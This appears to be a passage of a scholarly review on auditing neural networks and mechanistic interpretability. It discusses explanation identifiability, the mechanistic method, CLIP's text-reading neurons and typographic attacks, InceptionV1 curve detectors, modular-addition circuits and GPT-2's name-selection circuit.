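*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a related problem, in which applicants pool the decisions and explanations a company gave them to check whether the explanations are accurate. Each explanation is a simple rule that is supposed to hold in a region around the applicant, so the group can test it only if other applicants fall in that region. The amount of data they need is therefore roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all applicants in the smallest region.

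With many features, that share can be tiny. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the classifier labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either misclassifies at least a sixth of the data in its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders often can't verify such explanations and that auditors need more access to the model. Their framework does not cover SHAP, and they accept that rules covering large regions can be checked when the data have few features.

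Applicants can't choose who else applies, whereas an auditor with access to the model can choose the inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for an auditor who wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature increases by up to δ. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input, n random queries detect the effect with a worst-case probability of

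1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detection with no false alarms. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90%, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

Knowing the type of model helps much more. *XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) finds that counterfactual explanations are extremely helpful for testing whether a linear classifier depends on a given feature. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves that an algorithm can learn an entire two-layer ReLU network from its gradients at chosen inputs. The number of gradients it needs depends on the size of the network but not on the number of input features.

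In the loan network, when debt rises past half of income, the gradient for debt jumps from 0 to −1 and the gradient for income from 0 to ½. An auditor who knows that the network is a sum of ReLU neurons can infer that one neuron compares debt with half of income. But the rewired network, where the room neuron is active on the other side of that threshold, has the same jumps. To tell which neuron the network contains, the auditor also has to know whether the design lets inputs pass through to the output unchanged.

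### When the function determines the weights

How many different networks share a function depends partly on what their neurons compute. In networks that use a smooth function called tanh instead of ReLU, the only redundancy comes from reordering neurons or reversing signs. ReLU networks have more freedom. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

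ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The left side needs two layers of neurons and the right side needs one, but both return 0 when x is below 0, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1.

Zhang and Bölcskei describe this redundancy completely for inputs between 0 and 1. They translate each network into a formula of a logic in which statements can be partly true, and prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function exactly when the logic's axioms can turn one formula into the other. A functional account therefore restricts the mechanism to networks that can be reached by applying these axioms. Those networks can still be very different inside, because applying the axioms can add or remove whole layers.

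If the auditor knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and of neurons in each, fewer networks could have produced the outputs. Some differences between networks still can't be detected, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer never changes the function the network computes. Neither does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has some settings of the weights for which these are the only changes that preserve the function. All sufficiently similar settings share this property.

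Grillo and Montúfar's title means that most architectures have some weights that the function determines, not that most trained networks do. They also construct networks from which no neuron can be removed but whose weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the output. Their work concerns ReLU networks without attention, so it does not settle the question for transformers.

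Network B is one of the fortunate cases. Among networks with one layer of two ReLU neurons and no direct connections from input to output, it is the only one with its function, apart from reordering and rescaling. But this is true only if the auditor knows the function for all inputs. If the auditor knows it only for inputs between 0 and 1, another network with the same architecture also fits:

D = 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 1) − 1

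Within that range, the second neuron is always active, so it replaces C's direct connections. Deleting ReLU(x₁ − x₂) changes the output at (1, 0) to −1, just as it does in C.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

Constructed examples don't show that training produces such differences. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 30 small networks trained to report whether a sequence of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. For two digits, this is exclusive-or. The networks read six digits one at a time, so there were only 64 possible inputs, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy.

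He and colleagues then searched each network for the smallest set of its six hidden neurons that carried the answer so far. To test a set, they replaced its activations with those from a different sequence and checked whether the network continued as if it had read that sequence instead. To succeed more than 90% of the time, they had to replace two neurons in ten of the networks, three in 19 and four in one. The number of neurons that carried the answer therefore varied among networks that made the same decisions for every possible input.

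The same test was run on six versions of GPT-2, a small language model, to find the attention heads that choose the right name in sentences about two people. OpenAI's original needed three heads and the other five needed two, although all six were at least 98.9% accurate. These models may well differ on other sentences, so equal accuracy on this one task is weaker evidence than equal behaviour on all inputs. The counts also depend on the 90% threshold. At 95%, among models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, some needed two heads and others needed three.

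He and colleagues also work out how much evidence an experiment can provide about a mechanism. They define D* as the average evidence per trial, under the best choice of experiments, against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. To confirm a true claim with an error rate of at most α, an auditor needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

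D* is zero for B and C if the auditor can only set inputs and read outputs. He and colleagues construct a noisier pair with the same problem: a network of four units that feed back into one another, and a chain that passes signals in one direction. Outputs at a fixed delay never distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four does so in about four. Internal access can therefore quickly distinguish networks that unlimited testing from outside cannot, although more than one mechanistic account may still fit what the auditor finds.

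### Questions that the function can answer

Many questions are only about the function a model computes, such as how many applicants a bank will refuse or whether the score changes with length of residence. The answers are the same for B and C, so it doesn't matter which one an examiner studies. If the model has few inputs or its output changes slowly, well-chosen queries may be all the examiner needs.

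An explanation can be useful without being informative in Günther and colleagues' sense. The refused loan applicant learned that one more year at her address would have been enough. This counterfactual is true and she can act on it, although we can infer almost nothing from it about other applicants if the bank's model could be any continuous function. Günther and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that explanation methods probe the model at other inputs, so we should judge the methods by what they reveal about the function. That standard is fair for an auditor but stricter than the applicant needs.

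The mechanism matters when someone wants to change the network, as the deletion in B and C shows, or use it on inputs outside the range the auditor tested. An auditor who has checked every input between 0 and 1 can't tell B from D, but for the input (3, 0), B outputs 3 and D outputs 5.

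## What must be added before partial findings explain the whole?

Deleting one neuron is enough to tell network B from network C, but the result doesn't explain either network. Findings about the inside of a network can be just as partial as findings about its outputs. The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that such findings explain a whole network only if researchers collect them in a coordinated investigation where each result helps to interpret the others.

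### Separate methods for separate questions

Kästner and Crook call the usual approach to explaining AI systems "divide and conquer". Researchers develop a range of methods, identify the situations in which people need explanations, and match a method to each situation. A developer choosing between two classifiers might use LIME, while a refused loan applicant might get a counterfactual. Kästner and Crook accept that this often meets the immediate need, but they object that the results don't add up to an account of how the system works as a whole. Each method picks up one kind of information, just as an EEG measures electrical activity in the brain but can't reveal the brain's structure. The results also tend to be unconnected, because each answers a separate question.

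They recommend studying a trained network as biologists study an organism, in order to arrive at what philosophers call a mechanistic explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. A regularity such as "scores fall as debt rises" doesn't qualify, because it leaves out what makes the scores fall. Biologists find mechanisms through a few kinds of work, which the loan network can illustrate:

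- Decomposition breaks a behaviour into smaller tasks. Scoring an applicant might consist of assessing debt and assessing length of residence.
- Localisation assigns each task to a part that might perform it, in this case one neuron each.
- Recomposition puts the parts back together. A researcher could build a new network from the description and compare its scores with the original's.

Researchers repeat these steps and revise their hypotheses as they learn more. Kästner and Crook also want severe tests, a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that the hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. Suppose the hypothesis is that a neuron compares debt with half of income. Checking that the neuron's activation rises with debt is a weak test, because many false hypotheses would pass it. A much more severe test is to check that the neuron becomes active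 at a debt of 20 for someone who earns 40, and at 30 for someone who earns 60.

Rabiza (2026) similarly argues for decomposition, localisation and recomposition in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, with examples from image recognition and language modelling.

### CLIP and the written labels

Kästner and Crook's first example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the picture as a phone. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness. A saliency map could highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the apple.

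Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and a picture of the word "spider". CLIP uses such neurons to classify images, so a written word can affect the classification in much the same way as the object it names.

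Goh and colleagues then pasted eight copies of a misleading word or symbol onto each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often CLIP switched to the category they intended. Without the added text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

| Added text | Intended wrong answer | Success rate | How the researchers found the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | Examining neurons |
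| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | Trying category names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | Examining neurons |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% | Examining neurons |

The last row is good evidence for Kästner and Crook. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, which suggested an attack that a search through category names would have missed. But a plain search found many of the attacks, including "iPod", "pizza" and "rifle". According to the contributions note published with Goh and colleagues' paper, CLIP's developer Alec Radford first noticed that the model was learning to read. He proposed testing it with misleading text after the team discovered that it used text to classify images. Anyone who knew that CLIP could read might have thought of the same test, so the failure was probably easier to foresee from CLIP's behaviour than Kästner and Crook suggest.

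The neurons explain the failures with labels, but not CLIP as a whole. Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable, found that another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, adds that CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, although the team found neither a neuron for the city nor a sensible combination of neurons, such as "California" and "city", that represented it.

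### The curve detectors in InceptionV1

The second example comes closer to a complete mechanistic account, but of something much smaller. An early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested that interpretation in several ways in *Curve Detectors*.

The researchers used feature visualisation, which generates an image to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, and it always produced curves. One of them sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly a particular neuron had responded to them. He had labelled nearly all the patches that activated it strongly as curves. When the team rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped responding and the next one started.

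Each result left some doubt, which other results could reduce. Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight into the curve detector, which gives an exact attribution because the detector adds up these products before applying ReLU. The attributions showed that the curves in the photographs had activated the neuron. They also revealed faint curves that the researcher sorting patches by hand had missed. To check whether the neurons recognised only a few kinds of curved object, the team drew artificial curves and varied their angle, radius and colour. The neurons responded to curves at the right angle, whatever the colour.

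These findings describe what the neurons detect. To find out how they do it, the researchers traced the neurons' connections back to the input, through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. The earliest neurons detect edges. Later ones combine edges into short lines, then longer lines and rough curves, and finally clean curves. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows the weights behind the last step. A curve detector has positive weights from an earlier, rougher detector at positions that form a curve, so it responds when small pieces of curve line up along that path. The same pattern recurs, rotated, for each of the other angles, which is why a few sentences can describe so many parameters.

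The researchers then tested their description by recomposition. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that they set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the same steps. Its responses to drawn curves were similar to InceptionV1's across a range of angles and radii. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe enough test to justify confidence in the account.

The rebuilt network shows that the described steps are enough to detect curves, but it can't show on its own that InceptionV1 takes those steps. Someone could mistakenly describe network B as having the parts of network C, build C by hand, and find that its outputs always matched B's. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate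 steps match as well. Comparing the responses of the final curve detectors tests behavioural faithfulness. The evidence for explanatory faithfulness comes mostly from InceptionV1's weights, because the researchers read the steps from them before building anything. The weights and the rebuilt network together make a much stronger case than either alone.

The account still has gaps. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand what many of the smaller weights do. The handmade network also lacked the original's tolerance of different colours and textures. Researchers later applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers and found more curve detectors, at angles the known neurons had not covered well. So a description can pass a demanding test and still leave out parts.

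The work was also slow. *Curve Detectors* reports that the team expected to understand the curve detectors in a week but spent months on them, even though they understood the basics at first glance. Kästner and Crook credit the wider project with explaining the first five layers of InceptionV1, which the rest of the network uses to recognise objects such as dogs and cars.

### Is the gap one of principle or of practice?

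Kästner and Crook call the problem with divide and conquer "principled", meaning that it isn't the fault of any particular method. But they grant that an ideal global method could in principle explain a whole network, and say only that no existing method comes close. They allow mechanistic researchers to use ordinary methods as tools, as the curve researchers did when they used attributions to rule out clocks. In their view, mechanistic interpretability is distinguished by how researchers coordinate their methods.

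Their argument combines two different problems. One is a matter of principle, because no set of outputs, gradients or counterfactuals can distinguish network B from network C. Better coordination won't help if all the findings concern outputs, so the researchers have to examine or change something inside the network.

The lack of connection between findings is a practical problem, and nothing in principle prevents researchers from solving it. Suppose a researcher knows that one neuron detects lines and another detects curves. These findings don't show whether the curve neuron uses the line neuron's output, but the researcher can look at the weight between them or delete the line neuron and see how the curve neuron responds. The missing findings are mostly about relations between parts, so more findings about single parts would not supply them.

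Output-based findings remain useful in this work. Williams and colleagues object to treating behavioural and mechanistic research as rivals, because behaviour limits which mechanisms are possible. They recommend looking for unusual failures, breakdowns in edge cases and other signs of a particular algorithm. An auditor studying network B or C, for example, could rule out A with a single query and then use an intervention to tell B from C. A counterfactual or an attribution can likewise narrow the search for a mechanism without describing one.

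### Objections to the mechanistic approach

Kästner and Crook reply to six objections, three of which concern whether the task is possible. Large networks may be too complicated, may use concepts that people lack, or may not divide into parts with distinct functions. Kästner and Crook answer that nobody has to examine GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one at a time, because a pattern can involve many parameters and recur many times. Software may also be able to do some of the searching. Scientists often invent or borrow concepts they lack, as the researchers who studied InceptionV1 borrowed the idea of recurring "motifs" from systems biology. The parts of a mechanism don't have to be single neurons, and only experiments can show how well a given network divides into parts.

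These replies are good reasons to try, but the curve detectors may be an unusually favourable case. Curves occur at every angle, so it isn't surprising that the network contains rotated copies of the same mechanism. The particular facts that Lillicrap and Kording emphasise, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil, are less likely to share a simple pattern like this.

Another objection is that neuroscientists' methods are a poor model to follow because, after decades of work, they still haven't produced a comprehensive account of the brain. Kästner and Crook point out that researchers know all of a network's weights, can carry out any experiment on it precisely, and can design networks that are easier to study. These advantages explain how the curve researchers could trace every connection back to the input. But as Lillicrap and Kording observed, knowing all the weights doesn't guarantee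 understanding.

The last two objections concern whether the work is worth the effort. The first is that developers may release new models faster than researchers can explain the old ones. Kästner and Crook hope that findings from one model will transfer to similar ones. They also suggest that the delay caused by requiring an explanation could be useful, because it would give political institutions time to react before developers deployed a system where the stakes are high. The second objection is that even a good mechanistic account of a model would not predict all its effects on society. They concede this limit, but expect such an account to generalise better than separate explanations do.

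How well findings transfer between networks is uncertain. The small networks in He and colleagues' study always gave the same answers but differed in how many neurons carried them. A researcher who understood one of these networks would have a good idea of what to look for in the next, but would still have to check it.

### From representation to organisation

Kästner and Crook say that researchers should coordinate their findings, but give only general guidance on which findings have to be connected. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more specific. They separate four claims that researchers often run together: that a network represents some information, that it uses the information, that a part plays a particular role, and that the roles are organised in a particular way. Each claim needs its own evidence. In the loan network,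 a researcher could test them on the refused applicant, who earns 40, owes 28 and has a score of −2:

| Question | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network represent how far debt exceeds half of income? | Compare this excess with the debt neuron's activation for many applicants | They match whenever there is an excess |
| Does it use this information? | Hold the debt neuron at zero | Her score rises from −2 to 6 |
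| What is the neuron's role? | Raise her income to 50 | The activation falls from 8 to 3, so the neuron doesn't compare debt with a fixed limit |
| How do the two neurons work together? | Hold both at zero | Her score rises by 12, the sum of the separate effects (8 and 4), so neither compensates for the other |

A network can represent information without using it. If the loan network had a third neuron that copied each applicant's income but was connected to the output with a weight of zero, a researcher could read incomes from that neuron perfectly, yet deleting it wouldn't change the output. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that real language models also encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

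An intervention can show that a part matters and still mislead researchers about its role. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers its song. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so the immediate effect doesn't isolate what that region does. Removing an attention head can instead make the head seem less important than it is if later heads compensate.

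Their example of organisation comes from mice that have to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Neurons on both sides of a motor area stay active during the delay. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered soon afterwards. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the delay ended. The two sides therefore seem to be partly redundant, with either able to restore the plan in the other. Neither experiment alone would have supported this conclusion. These partial findings yield more together because the researchers chose the experiments to distinguish between possible arrangements of the same parts.

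Hu and colleagues also warn that results depend on how they are measured, and that researchers shouldn't assume that neurons, groups of neurons or whole circuits are the right parts to describe. They recommend checking which findings stay the same when the training or the measurement changes, and revising the choice of parts if necessary. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists can treat the firing of a neuron as one step in a larger mechanism, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Two accounts of a network may likewise both be correct at different levels, and the choice between them then depends on what the researcher wants to predict or change. Researchers therefore have to state the level of each finding before combining it with others.

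Hu and colleagues ran no experiments and took their examples from earlier studies. They don't show that following these principles leads researchers to more accurate accounts. The principles also provide no measure of how much of a network's behaviour the organised parts explain, so a researcher could follow every principle and still not know how much was missing.

### Checking that the parts add up

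Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a formal test of whether explanations of parts amount to an explanation of the whole. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how things combine. A researcher starts with a diagram of the network's parts and connections, and can get from there to an explanation by two routes. One route is to explain each part directly and combine these explanations in the way the diagram connects the parts. The other is to work out what the parts and the whole network compute, and then explain that behaviour. Both routes must lead to the same explanation. Mathematicians say in that case that the routes "commute":

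explanation from structure = explanation of what the structure computes

For example, Network B computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). We can label one neuron "how far x₁ exceeds x₂" and the other "how far x₂ exceeds x₁". The network adds their activations, and at least one of these is always zero, so the combined explanation is "the distance between x₁ and x₂". When we run the network on many inputs, its output matches that distance.

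Suppose we had labelled each neuron "half the distance between x₁ and x₂". The two labels would still add up to the right description of the network. But for the input (1, 0), the neurons' activations are 1 and 0, not the ½ each that the labels imply. The condition applies to every part as well as to the whole, so it rules out these labels even though their errors cancel. A researcher who only compared the combined explanation with the network's outputs would have accepted them.

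A label can be true and commute but still be useless, as when every neuron is labeled "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require explanations to be faithful, meaning that someone can reconstruct what each part computes from its explanation, within a chosen margin of error.

Many explanations could meet these conditions, including a list of all the weights, so Gauderis and colleagues prefer the simplest. They measure simplicity by the number of bits it takes to describe something:

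bits to describe the behaviour = bits for the explanation + bits to correct its errors

The first term on the right is the explanation's complexity, and the second measures how unfaithful it is. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections, whereas the full list of weights needs none but is very long. Gauderis and colleagues look for the least complex explanation whose errors stay within a set limit.

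They illustrate the search with a small linear model that identifies two animals and two colours from 64 input features. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection in the diagram:

| Description of the model | Weights | Parts and connections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour parts that share an intermediate result | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
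| The same, but the colour part no longer receives the shared result | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The last description is the shortest, and it also makes clear that the model identifies colours independently of animals. Gauderis and colleagues hope that shorter descriptions of networks will generally be easier to understand too, but they acknowledge that this won't always happen. A rewritten network might have fewer parts that are each harder to interpret, so they count the rewriting as an improvement only if it shortens the network's description by at least as much as it increases the difficulty of interpreting the network.

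Rewriting the network can also lose the mechanism. Network B has six weights and network C has five, but both have the same output for every input. A search that only had to preserve the outputs could therefore replace B with C and then explain C's parts. The explanation would be short and would commute for C, but it would wrongly predict that deleting ReLU(x₁ − x₂) changes B's output at (1, 0) to −1. Gauderis and colleagues recognise this risk in their comparison of existing methods. If a rewritten model has to match the original only as a whole, its parts may not correspond to anything in the original, but requiring a part-by-part match prevents the search from finding functions that are spread over several of the original parts. Researchers have to balance these two problems, and for a mechanistic account they need to check the result by intervening on the original network.

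Gauderis and colleagues prove their results about description length mathematically, but they don't apply the framework to a trained network or measure how difficult people find any explanation. Their animal-and-colour model is an illustration, with sizes they chose themselves. Their guarantee that a shorter description gives a more concise explanation depends on counting bits in a way that makes shorter descriptions at least as easy to interpret. They don't construct such a count, and they say the simple one in their example doesn't have this property. They leave automating the search to future work, but cite early results suggesting that networks built from tensors (multidimensional arrays of numbers) could make it practical.

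## How are mechanistic accounts of single tasks built, and do they add up?

Researchers who study trained networks usually try to explain one narrow task at a time. Two accounts are especially detailed. One explains how a small network does a kind of addition, and the other explains how a language model picks the right name in a sentence.

### Ablation and patching

When researchers ablate (remove) part of a network, their choice of what to put in its place can reverse the conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model for their effect on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost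 nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero removed a constant signal that the model relied on. Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular answer.

Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. The refused loan applicant scores −2, and a neighbour who differs from her only in owing 22 instead of 28 scores 4. The debt neuron's activation is 8 for the applicant and 2 for the neighbour. Copying the neighbour's value into the applicant's run raises her score to 4, so the debt neuron accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

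Path patching copies the new value along chosen connections only. In network C, which computes 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ + x₂, the first input reaches the output both through the neuron and directly. For the input (1, 0), the output is 1. Changing x₁ to 0 has these effects:

| Where x₁ changes to 0 | Output |
|---|---|
| Direct connection only | 2 |
| Connection to the neuron only | −1 |
| Both | 0 |

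Ordinary patching gives only the last row, which hides the fact that the two routes have opposite effects.

### Causal abstraction

These experiments test one part or connection at a time. Causal abstraction tests a whole proposed algorithm, by checking that an intervention on the algorithm has the same result as the matching intervention on the network. The researcher:

1. writes down the algorithm's intermediate variables and says which part of the network holds each one;
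2. runs the algorithm on one input, but gives one variable the value it would have for a second input;
3. runs the network on the first input, but copies in the matching activations from its run on the second;
4. compares the two outputs.

The share of input pairs for which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

For example, someone might propose that a network computes exclusive-or with two checks, "is at least one input 1?" and "are both inputs 1?", and outputs 1 if only the first is true. This gives the right output for all four inputs, so ordinary testing can't refute it for either network A or network B. Suppose the proposal assigns the first check to each network's first neuron and the second check to its second neuron, and any output above ½ counts as 1. In network A, every swap of activations between inputs then gives the predicted result. In network B, suppose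 we run (0, 0) but give the first neuron its activation for (0, 1). The output should be 1 under the proposal, because the first check is now true. But that activation is ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so B still outputs 0, and the proposal is wrong about B.

### Modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 30 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

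Nanda and colleagues found that the network places numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds angles. It does this at several frequencies k, each of which arranges the numbers in a different order:

1. It converts a and b into the sines and cosines of 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113.
2. It combines them into the sine and cosine of 2πk(a + b)/113, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
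3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).
4. It adds up the scores from all the frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the top score at every frequency. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all have equal weight, three of the possible answers to 100 + 30 score as follows:

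| Answer | Frequency 14 alone | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

With a single frequency, the right answer scores highest, but only by a small margin. Wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at others, so adding the frequencies widens the margin.

Several findings support this account. The weights that convert numbers into vectors contain only six large frequencies, and the later layers use five of them. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five, capture nearly all of the matrix that turns neuron activations into scores. The cosine formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all inputs and answers. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a simple function of a single frequency, and replacing them with that function did not change accuracy.

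Ablations also supported the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly increased the loss, a measure of prediction error. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. The loss was already tiny, so the absolute improvement was small, but it means the other components were not helping. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output made the network do worse than random guessing.

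The account also explained a jump in accuracy on unseen pairs during training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and with those frequencies removed. The circular algorithm had developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before the jump. Accuracy jumped as training removed what remained of the memorised solution. Someone who watched only the accuracy would have thought that the network learned the algorithm suddenly.

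### The Clock and the Pizza

A similar network can use a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock, and found that a network with fixed, equal attention weights used another, which they called the Pizza. Instead of adding the angles of a and b, it averages their positions on the circle and works out the answer from the midpoint. The score becomes

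|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The first factor is small when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network uses several circles to compensate, with different pairs opposite each other in each. It got 32.8% of its answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

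In experiments that isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in scores and the Clock formula 75%. A formula can therefore explain most of the variation in a network's scores and still describe the wrong algorithm.

Two later papers argue that the algorithms are more alike than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) finds that neurons in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention all respond to numbers that are close together on some circle. Each network finds the answer where these groups of numbers overlap. The paper compares Clock and Pizza to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

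In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined trained models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, the inputs to the neurons for one frequency formed a flat disc, as the Pizza's averaging predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not arise naturally in practice.

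Researchers in this debate agree that the networks use circles and a handful of frequencies, but they disagree about the middle step, how the networks combine a and b. That question was still open almost three years after Nanda and colleagues reported fully reverse-engineering the algorithm. The circular part of the account has held up well. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds periodic features combined by trigonometric identities even in an image-generating model that learned modular addition from pictures.

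### Turning an account into a proof

*Evaluating Explanations* describes one way to find out how much an account leaves unexplained, which is to use the account to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A program takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation and computes this minimum. If the explanation is good, the program can prove a high minimum without running the network on every input.

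The early accounts of modular addition were not ready for this, because they said what went into and came out of the block of neurons but not how the neurons transformed it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled the gap for Pizza networks. If s is the angle for a + b and t the angle for c, then

∫ ReLU(cos(s/2 + φ)) × cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − t)

where φ runs from −π to π. The right side is the score the network needs, apart from a constant. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, so the neurons together approximate the integral. The formula requires the shift on a neuron's output side to be twice the shift on its input side, and in the trained weights it almost exactly was.

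Yip and colleagues used this to prove limits on the error of the neurons' combined output, in time proportional to the number of parameters. They counted a limit as a success if it was smaller than the quantity being approximated, which is a modest standard. They also explain that the scores of Pizza networks can look like Clock scores because the networks use extra frequencies, at twice the main ones, to correct for pairs on opposite sides of the circle.

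*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which studied transformers that pick the largest number in a list, identifies "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. Each step of a real network deviates slightly from its description, and the deviations follow no pattern that could be summarised. A proof therefore has to allow for the worst case, in which the errors all add up. As a result, descriptions that are each nearly right can still give only a weak guarantee about the whole network.

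### Choosing the right name in GPT-2

The addition network performs only one task, so an account of that task covers the whole network. In a language model, a single task is a tiny part of what the network does, so researchers first have to find the parts involved. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified those parts for one task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. He and colleagues later tested the same model on the same task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's score was 3.56 higher on average.

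A simple method solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out these steps by working backwards from the output with path patching. They replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the gap between the names fell. Having found the heads that mattered most, they repeated the process to find the earlier heads that influenced those. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

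| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction heads | Send the same signal, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
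| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" if the ordinary name movers are missing |

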